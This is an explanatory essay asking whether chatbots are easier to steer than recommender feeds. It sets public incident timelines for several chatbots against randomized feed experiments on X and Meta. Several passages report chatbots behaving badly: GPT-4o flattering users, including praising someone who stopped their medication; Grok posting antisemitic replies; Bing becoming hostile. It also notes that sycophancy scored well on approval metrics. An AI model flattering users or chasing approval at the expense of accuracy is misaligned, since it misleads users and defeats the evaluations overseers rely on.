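# Whether readable individual outputs make chatbots easier to steer than recommender feeds

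## The argument, the counter-argument and the two systems compared

A recommender feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform such as X or Facebook ranks for each user by scoring each item. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a language model to generate answers to its users. Companies adjust both kinds of system several times a year or more, and some adjustments have had effects the companies did not want. The claim that chatbots are easier to control than feeds is based on a difference in how people discover these effects.

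In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. The blogger Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, mentions Twitter posts in which the chatbot agreed with users that they were prophets sent by God. A stranger who reads one such answer can tell that something has gone wrong. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching users from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one for seven weeks made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities. That effect is visible only in a comparison between two groups of people, so a stranger could not find it by reading one participant's feed.

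### How a feed orders posts

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, that is, by how likely a user is to like, share, answer or otherwise act on each one. Machine-learned models estimate the probability of each action from records of what users did before. The platform then multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, the number that fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the products. For a user u and an item i, with n possible actions:

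score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here w₁ might be the weight of a like and p₁(u, i) the estimated chance that this user will like this item. Items with higher scores appear higher in the feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan identified this sum as the core of the system whose code Twitter published in March 2023, though the system has many other parts.

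The weights matter as much as the predictions. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), the file that Twitter first released made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered worth 75. The table below applies the weights for likes, retweets and replies to two posts, using probabilities invented for illustration.

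| Action | Weight (retweet = 1) | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.1% | 0.027 | 1% | 0.270 |
| Score | | | 0.097 | | 0.285 |

Post A is five times as likely to get a like, but post B scores almost three times as high because people are more likely to reply to it. If Twitter had set the reply weight to 1, post A would have ranked first, with a score of 0.071 to post B's 0.025. An engineer can make that change by editing one number, without retraining the models that supply the probabilities. Platforms often edit these weights. Twitter kept its weights in a separate file for that reason, and had already changed them once by the time Narayanan wrote.

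Predicting how a change to a weight will affect people's feeds is much harder. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. Reach depends on a feedback loop between what the feed shows users and how they react. Facebook had a simpler version of this problem. Nieman Lab (2021), relaying a *Washington Post* investigation of internal documents, reported that Facebook could halve the score of a post its algorithms classified as bad. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even when their scores were halved.

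The formula has remained in use through several changes in the technology around it. When X released the code of its feed in January 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* that the company had removed every hand-designed feature. A transformer, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots, now estimates the probabilities from each user's history. According to the documentation X published with the code, the final score is still a weighted combination of these probabilities.

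### How post-training shapes a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions the way its maker wants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the flattering update, gives the fullest description of this process for ChatGPT.

OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and reward signals score them. A signal may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, or whether it conforms to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more common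 and low-scoring kinds rarer. The choice and weighting of the signals determine how the trained model behaves.

That weighting resembles the feed's, but it acts at a different time. A feed applies its ranking weights each time someone opens the app. A reward signal acts only during training, when it makes small changes to an enormous number of internal parameters, so nobody can open the finished model and turn down the signal for user approval. The model uses the same parameters for every subject it can discuss, so training on one kind of conversation can change how it behaves in others. Researchers call this generalisation. Post-training depends on it, since no company could train on every question its users will ask, but it is also how unwanted behaviour spreads.

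Chatbot makers have one control that doesn't require retraining, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions they place before every conversation. They can release a new version within hours. The system prompt can change less about the model's behavior than training can, because training shapes how the model responds to any instruction.

In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For such an update, the company often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into a single model.

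### Two kinds of failure and four steps of steering

A legible failure is one that a reader can recognise from a single output, as with the prophet answers. A statistical harm can be detected only by comparing groups of users or looking at changes over time. The shift in policy priorities on X would be an example, though someone who shares those priorities might not consider it a harm.

Feeds and chatbots can both produce legible failures and statistical ones. A feed fails legibly when it shows a small child a gruesome video. A chatbot would do statistical harm if it moved millions of users' opinions by a point or two, even if each conversation looked reasonable. Legibility also depends on the reader. A pharmacist would notice a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer, but most patients would not. The case that chatbots are easier to steer therefore requires only that their typical failures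 be legible more often than those of feeds.

Steering means getting a system to behave as its maker intends. It is useful to divide it into four steps:

- Noticing. Someone recognises that the system has behaved badly, and the maker learns of it.
- Tracing. The maker works out which change, or which combination of changes, produced the behaviour.
- Reversing. The maker removes the behaviour by editing a ranking weight or a system prompt, by retraining, or by a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one.
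- Foreseeing. The maker predicts before release what a change will do, including a change that it intends as a repair.

A company can succeed at one step and fail at another. For example, it can roll back an update without knowing what was wrong with it. The definition also doesn't require the maker's intentions to be good. A platform that tries to make people scroll for longer, and succeeds, has steered its feed successfully whatever its users think of the result.

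### The argument from readable outputs

The case for chatbots circulates as an intuition, and no full published statement of it seems to exist. A reconstruction runs as follows.

1. A chatbot's output is text that its user reads and can pass on, and its typical failures are legible.
2. Users therefore notice failures soon after a release, and the maker soon hears of them.
3. A maker that hears of a failure early can reverse it early.
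4. The typical harms of a feed are statistical, so that proof of them arrives late and reversal later still.
5. Chatbots are therefore easier to steer than feeds.

OpenAI comes close to the second and third premises in its account of the flattering update. For subtle problems such as changes of tone, it wrote, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". It added that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and promised to keep fixing issues quickly. However, OpenAI doesn't compare chatbots with feeds, and a company that has just withdrawn a faulty product has reason to present discovery by users as normal. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) said the account reminded him of a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service has gone down, except that the incident was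 "an AI personality bug". The comparison fits the argument because engineers notice, undo and explain outages quickly, but Willison drew no conclusion about which systems are easier to steer.

The third premise gives chatbots less of an advantage than it seems to, because a feed's ranking weight is at least as easy to edit as a system prompt, and a platform can also restore last month's weights. Readable outputs help people decide sooner to act, but they don't make the change itself any faster. The fourth premise describes the position of outsiders better than that of the platform. X or Facebook can run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. The company can then see differences between the groups that no user can see, but only in what it has decided to measure.

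But the argument depends mostly on the step from premises about noticing and reversing to a conclusion about steering as a whole. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because they think the hard part of steering a chatbot is knowing what the next change will do.

### The objection from training changes

The argument's critics seem to hold this position, but none of them has set it out in full, so it too needs some reconstruction.

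1. A rollback restores the old model along with its old faults. To improve on that model, the maker has to train again.
2. A change in training generalises to situations outside the training, and it interacts with whatever other changes the maker has made.
3. The maker's tests cover the failures that someone has thought of.
4. Each correction can therefore introduce a failure that nobody foresaw, and the speed with which users caught the last one does not prevent the next.

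OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial statement on the affair, supports the first premise. Beyond the rollback, the steps the company planned included "refining core training techniques and system prompts", so the repair was partly another training change. OpenAI's later account bears on the second premise. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment and hedged it with "may".

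*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2025), comes closest to stating the objection in general terms. Mowshowitz concluded from the episode that adding new signals, "or other fiddling", can upset an existing balance and undo earlier fixes, so that "in general problems don't stay solved". He also asked about failures for which OpenAI has no specific test, and complained that it tests for particular things and never for worrying things in general. He quotes two people who made narrower claims. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, predicted that the company's way of training on user feedback would inevitably cause more trouble of the same sort. Both were talking about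 one kind of signal, and neither went as far as claiming that corrections in general have unforeseeable effects.

The flattering update is an awkward example for that wider claim. Mowshowitz calls thumbs-up data a known cause of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. If the cause was known, a well-informed team could have predicted the effect. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee whom he quotes, stressed that the company had run no evaluations for sycophancy before the launch, even though its Model Spec discourages the behaviour. Mowshowitz proposes the obvious remedy, which is to test for everything in the Model Spec. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI did not foresee the failure, but much weaker evidence that it could not have foreseen it. The objection is strongest for failures that nobody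 has thought of yet, because nobody can write tests for them.

Even if the objection is right, it does not settle how chatbots compare with feeds, because changes to a feed also have unwelcome effects. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook once counted an emoji reaction such as "angry" or "love" as five likes. The company's data scientists later confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. To show that chatbots are no easier to steer, a critic would have to argue that the effects of training changes are harder to predict than those of changes to ranking weights. The Facebook case offers some support for this argument. An employee had asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Anyone could have made that guess from the weight alone, and it proved right. Narayanan's essay for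 the Knight First Amendment Institute counts against the argument. He described a loop between users and feed, and wrote that understanding how it works takes extensive research and experiment.

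## How a bad chatbot answer gets noticed

Noticing a bad answer is the step where readable outputs should help most. The April 2025 update that made OpenAI's chatbot flatter users is a good first test, because OpenAI published a timeline of the episode and described what its own checks had shown before the release.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement. For two days its staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery quickly. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted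 to keep the service stable.

Users complained publicly over the same weekend. A VentureBeat (2025) article that Monday collected examples from X and Reddit and quoted a post from the night before in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the old version was back everywhere after about five.

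Some of the flattery was probably older than 24 April, since Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". It is also unclear who noticed the problem first. OpenAI lists user feedback as one signal among several. According to Futurism, Steven Adler, the former employee who had criticised the lack of sycophancy tests, thought the company didn't know the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter, though he was judging from outside.

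### What OpenAI's checks had shown

The model had passed through several kinds of check before its release, and most of the results were favourable.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
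| Expert testers | How the model felt in extended use | Some found its behaviour slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Launch test for sycophancy | | None existed |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. The expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to these testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over people who had used the model.

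OpenAI's A/B test compared approval between groups. Flattery tends to raise approval, so the chatbot's flattery showed up as an improvement, though anyone who read the worst answers could see that it was a fault.

### Why outsiders could see it

A reader can see that each of these three chatbot answers is bad. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit example in which ChatGPT called a user's plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". VentureBeat found another in which someone asked about their own IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English and received an estimate of 130 to 145. In a third, the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left a family that was sending radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot said it was proud of them.

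The Reddit user also published the prompt, so anyone who suspected a faked screenshot could try it. Several of the best-known examples were experiments like this. The message about radio signals came from an account that regularly criticises AI, and VentureBeat presents it as an example prompt, not as a real person's confession. People who had seen one bad answer could look for others. Feeds are much harder to test this way, because a user who sends a friend a screenshot of a disturbing feed can't send the personal history that produced it.

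Posts on X and Reddit then brought the examples together. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI code-sharing company Hugging Face, reposted one Reddit complaint to his followers with a warning about manipulation. Readers who might have dismissed a single odd answer now saw a pattern and could compare it with their own conversations.

Most of the flattery was probably much milder than these examples. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking for feedback on an outline and hearing that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admitted that she enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. One such compliment doesn't prove that the chatbot was at fault, since the outline might have been very good. Many of the flattering answers were similarly hard to tell from ordinary encouragement,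 and the fault was exposed by the few that any stranger could recognise.

### How many examples reach the public

A simple calculation shows why a large chatbot's worst answers come to light so quickly. Let N be the number of conversations in a week, f the share of them that contain a flagrant answer (one that the user recognises as clearly wrong), and s the share of those users who post it. Then:

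expected posts per week = N · f · s

At the time of the update OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. That is a count of people, so the calculation assumes one conversation each, which is surely too low. The other two values are also assumptions, as neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have measured them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a flagrant answer, and one user in 10,000 who receives such an answer posts it, the result is:

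500,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 50 posts per week

The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Situation | Conversations a week | Flagrant answers | Expected posts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 500,000,000 | 500,000 | 50 |
| Trial on 1% of users | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Full release, fault 100 times rarer | 500,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot with a small audience | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
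| Full release, no answer recognisably wrong | 500,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Fifty posts a week is about seven a day. If users post independently of one another, the chance of a day without a post is less than one in 1,000. But in a trial on 1% of users, about six weeks in ten would pass without one. Public complaint is therefore a poor way to catch even an obvious fault before full release.

The company can also look for bad answers itself, without waiting for users to post them. The 1% trial would contain about 5,000 flagrant answers, and someone who read 3,000 conversations chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In its description of its A/B tests, OpenAI mentions aggregate measures such as thumbs and usage patterns, but not reading the conversations. If the assumed rates are roughly right, OpenAI could have found the fault before launch by reading ChatGPT's answers,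 though this would have meant looking into its users' conversations.

The last row of the table matters most for the comparison with feeds. If no single answer is recognisably wrong, the expected number of posts is zero, however large the audience. This row includes statistical harms and small rises in the rate of ordinary mistakes. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports one such rise. When OpenAI again made ChatGPT's free version less flattering in October 2026, the company's own tests found more factual errors on all six measures. No user could have worked that out from one wrong answer.

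The formula holds f and s fixed, but both rise once a fault becomes well known, because people try to provoke bad answers and are keener to share them. The estimate of fifty posts therefore applies best to the first days, before people know what to look for.

### Faster and slower cases

Other companies' failures mostly fit this picture. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. On 15 February, the same week people began to get access, Willison (2023) published *Bing*, which went through the strange things the chatbot had written. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. The company thought most users would never run into this. By 17 February, according to Fortune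 (2023), it had updated the service several times in response to feedback. It then announced a limit of five turns per conversation in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

Microsoft also reported that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers that first week were thumbs up. As with ChatGPT two years later, the trouble was obvious from a few long transcripts but not visible in the approval figures.

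Google took longer to act on a fault that was just as visible. Its Gemini app began generating images of people at the beginning of February 2024. Some of its historical images showed racially diverse people where that was plainly inaccurate. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), users began to notice problems shortly after the launch, but widespread criticism came only in the week of 23 February. Google switched off images of people that week. The company's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), thanks users for their feedback but doesn't mention when Google's staff first heard of the problem. The delay suggests that a few early reports may not be enough to make a company act, even when each is convincing.

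The fastest case involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to people on X who mention it in a post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays the company's explanation that a code change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. By the next morning staff had seen the results, which included antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI (2025) put the shutdown at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the change. Grok's replies on X are public posts, so nobody has to share a screenshot, and s in the formula is close to 1. At the same assumed rate of flagrant answers, Grok would need only 50,000 replies to produce the 50 public examples that ChatGPT gets from 500 million conversations.

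Two episodes at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, went much more slowly. On 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at 0.8% of requests, eight times the rate of flagrant answers assumed above for ChatGPT. Users started complaining early that month, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. They deployed a fix on 4 September.

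An invented example shows why a fault in 0.8% of answers was so hard to see. If a chatbot normally receives 2,000 complaints a week, chance alone would typically move that figure up or down by about 45. If a degraded answer is three times as likely to draw a complaint as a normal one, a fault in 0.8% of answers adds 32 complaints, which is less than the usual fluctuation. At 16%, the share that Anthropic's error reached in its worst hour on 31 August, the fault would add complaints at a rate of 640 a week. Complaints about mediocre answers are evidence of a fault only in aggregate, much as the harms of a feed are visible only in aggregate.

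On 25 August a separate fault at Anthropic, a misconfiguration, caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, which anyone would recognise as an error. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days, compared with thirty for the routing error. The comparison is rough because the company was opening its investigation around the time the stray characters first appeared.

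Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, none of which involved retraining a model. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering. On 26 March a faulty update made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It undid these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

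Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but again struggled to separate them from ordinary variation. At first, neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A programmer who receives clumsy code can't tell whether the product has become worse or the task was hard. Users still complained loudly. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and people who felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints of the previous two months had been "grounded in real problems".

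| Failure | Start | First fix or shutdown | Time taken | Recognisable from one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, extremist replies | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours | Yes |
| GPT-4o, flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days | In extreme cases |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | No |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Yes |
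| Bing, hostile long chats | Early February 2023 | Mid-February | Under 2 weeks | Yes |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Rarely |
| Gemini, inaccurate images | Early February 2024 | Week of 23 February | About 3 weeks | Yes |
| Claude, routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | No |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | No |

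The times include the company's response as well as detection. Users told Anthropic soon after 4 March that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but the company first tried to make the reasoning setting easier to find, and restored the old default only after more customers objected. Anthropic removed the instruction to keep answers short quickly because it was already investigating when it released that change, and a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A company that is actively looking for a fault can find it within days, even when it is invisible in single answers.

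Even so, the cases fit the argument from readable outputs. The two slowest involved faults that no one could recognise from a single answer, while the two fastest produced answers that shocked strangers.

### The failures missing from the record

These cases became known because somebody noticed them, so how quickly people noticed them is a poor guide to chatbot failures in general. Suppose makers introduce 100 faults in a year, users find 20 of them within a week because the answers are outrageous, and nobody ever finds the other 80. Anyone who studied only the published cases would conclude that users catch every fault within a week.

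The bias would remain even if every fault were eventually discovered. Chatbots with mass audiences have existed only since late 2022, so a fault that takes ten years to discover can't yet be on any list. Companies also decide which failures to explain. In 2025, Anthropic shared technical details about its infrastructure after weeks of complaints, and remarked that it does not usually share so much. A fault that a company finds and repairs quietly may never become public, which could make detection look slower than it is. We can't tell from the published cases which distortion is larger.

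When a widely used chatbot gives answers that a stranger can recognise as bad, the public usually finds them within days. The mechanism is simple enough to trust beyond the handful of cases. Published incidents cannot show how often chatbot failures are of that kind. The Anthropic cases show that less visible failures exist, but these came to light through an unusual group of users. Programmers work with Claude Code for hours a day, have some idea of what good code looks like, and complained for weeks until the company found the causes. Anthropic credited the people who sent in reports or posted specific examples that it could reproduce. Users are unlikely to send many such reports about a fault they enjoy, such as the milder compliments that Goldman received.

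## Why harm from a feed takes years to establish

People who suspect that a feed has harmed them have no reproducible example to send to its maker, unlike the programmers who complained about Claude Code. The harms that critics attribute to feeds are mostly changes in what people believe or how they feel, which have many possible causes. Establishing the harm requires separating the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened to them.

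### What a critic has to show

A feed could change its users by showing them many posts that each look harmless, so individual posts are a poor place to start looking for harm. Researchers can still count the items that are bad in themselves. In *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) pooled 151 audits of recommendation systems, including those of YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. They classed 8% to 10% of recommendations as potentially harmful, for instance because they spread misinformation or were unsafe for children. They did not claim that these items had harmed anybody, and their count does not measure the combined effect of all the other posts.

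Reading someone's whole feed doesn't settle the question either, because feeds differ so much between users. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts that some of their participants would see under each feed setting. Among Republicans and independents, conservative posts made up 54.2% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 52.4% in the chronological one. Among Democrats, the figures were 9.3% and 5.4%. The algorithm added two to four percentage points, while the user's own politics accounted for a difference of about 45. Anyone who saw a single conservative feed would reasonably attribute it to the user's tastes. To measure the algorithm's contribution, the researchers compared about 130,000 political posts from each kind of feed.

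Users also choose whom to follow. A conservative who follows conservative accounts will see conservative posts and hold conservative opinions under any ranking, so a correlation between feeds and opinions is weak evidence that the ranking shaped those opinions. Comparing people who follow the same accounts would control for this choice but could miss part of the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm also recommends accounts and may change whom people follow.

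Nobody can directly observe what a feed's users would have thought under a different ranking, so researchers usually assign people to different feeds at random. If the groups are large, differences in age, politics and temperament roughly cancel out, and a gap between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the feed.

### How many people an experiment needs

Opinions vary widely for reasons unrelated to any feed, and this variation can hide a small effect. Researchers therefore measure effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. If a study compares two groups of n people each, chance alone will typically make their averages differ by √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error.

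By convention, researchers accept an effect as real if chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, which means a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance of passing this test when the effect exists. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. For an effect of d standard deviations this gives:

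d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Because the effect is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Chance that a random member of the affected group scores higher than a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64% |
| 0.12 | about 1,100 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 50.6% |

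The last column shows how little one person's case can prove. With an effect of 0.12, someone who met one member of each group and guessed from their opinions which one had used the algorithmic feed would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Effects this small can still matter on a large platform. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.02 moves about 0.8% of people from one side of the midpoint to the other. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra put X's American audience at 54 to 55 million adults, though she warned such figures are uncertain. For an audience of that size, 0.8% would be about 430,000 people.

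A platform can find enough participants far more easily. With ten million users in each group of an A/B test, the same rule gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.0013 standard deviations. But a platform's logs record what people click and how long they stay. To learn whether users' political opinions or mood had changed, the company would have to ask them and keep the groups separate long enough to see a change.

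### The experiment on X

In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier and colleagues could therefore run an experiment without the company's help, by randomly assigning people to one of the feeds and paying them to stay on it. The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 people in the United States. Of these, 6,043 were active on X and completed a first survey, and 4,965 also completed a second, on average seven weeks later. They earned $3 for completing both surveys and keeping to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

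Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analysed the two groups separately so that they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations. "Affective polarisation" means the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other.

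| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
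| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and on every attitude measure, shifting attitudes toward more conservative or pro-Kremlin positions. It did not make people identify more strongly with a party or dislike the other side more. Switching it off had no significant effect on any measure. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary by the University of St. Gallen, one of the researchers' universities, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

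The figure of 0.12 comes from groups of about 600 people each, roughly half of what the rule requires. The researchers made up the difference by adjusting for what they already knew about each participant, such as age, party and habits on X. Their reported margin of error is about the same as 2,100 people would have given without the adjustment, close to the total of 2,200 that the rule requires. Even so, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.21. With the same methods, an experiment designed to detect an effect of 0.02 would need 36 times as many participants, and YouGov would have to contact nearly 480,000 people.

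The result also may not apply to all users. The people who switched the algorithm on had earlier chosen to avoid it, and they were on average older, better educated and heavier users of X than the rest. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two samples to resemble each other, though they accept that personality differences could still play a part. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

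The researchers attribute the difference between switching on and switching off to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations (11% of posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed) and more from political activists (27% compared with 22%). People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept the accounts they had already followed, so they went on seeing similar posts. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who also spoke to Science Media Centre Spain, thought that the algorithm was promoting whatever was most engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative, and that the same system could push users in another direction in another country.

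The fieldwork ended in September 2023. *Nature* received the paper in December 2024, accepted it in January 2026 and published it online that February, 29 months after the fieldwork. By then X had rebuilt its ranking system, as the code it released in January 2026 showed. The best evidence about the political effects of X's feed therefore comes from a version that no longer exists. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist who commented on the study, pointed out that the results could be different today.

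### The earlier null result

Until then, the leading experiment on feed ranking had detected no political effect. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results appeared in *Science* in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the change altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

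The two experiments agree better than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of taking an algorithmic feed away from people who already had one, and on X that change had no effect either. The null result on X wasn't due to a small sample, because each group in that comparison had more than 1,800 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.12 comfortably. If an algorithm influences people mainly when they first start using it, for example by introducing them to accounts they then follow, an experiment that removes it years later will miss most of its influence. The Meta study is good evidence about what would happen if Facebook switched its algorithm off, but much weaker evidence about what the algorithm has already done.

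A separate dispute is whether the experiment tested Facebook's normal feed. In 2024, four years after the election, *Science* published a letter responding to the study, in which Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election in ways that reduced misinformation. If they are right, participants who kept the algorithmic feed saw less misinformation than usual, and the study would understate the difference between Facebook's normal ranking and a chronological feed. That wouldn't show that the normal feed changes people's politics.

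Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their work has the same weakness, because a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. They worked independently of X, which avoided some of the concerns about studies run with a platform, but they didn't control the ranking.

### Re-ranking posts in the browser

A newer method gives researchers some of that control. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange X's algorithmic feed on participants' own computers, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party either up or down. The experiment took ten days, and the re-ranking changed affective polarisation, which seven weeks of X's own algorithm had not changed.

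The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Turning on X's algorithm shows people more entertainment, more posts from activists and much less news. The extension changed only how prominently hostile posts appeared, so it more narrowly targeted the content most likely to affect how people feel about the other party.

Browser experiments are faster because researchers can test a ranking without waiting for a platform to introduce it or cooperate. They can also compare two rankings that differ in one respect, which makes the cause of any effect much clearer. But their results concern a ranking they designed themselves. Even if an experiment shows that demoting hostile posts would reduce hostility, it can't establish how much hostility X's ranking has already caused. A ten-day trial is also too short to reveal harms that build up over years.

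### What American courts decided in 2026

Courts have to rule without waiting for better experiments. In 2026, American judges and juries decided for the first time whether social media companies had harmed minors, and they used several kinds of evidence that reviewers at a scientific journal would treat with more caution.

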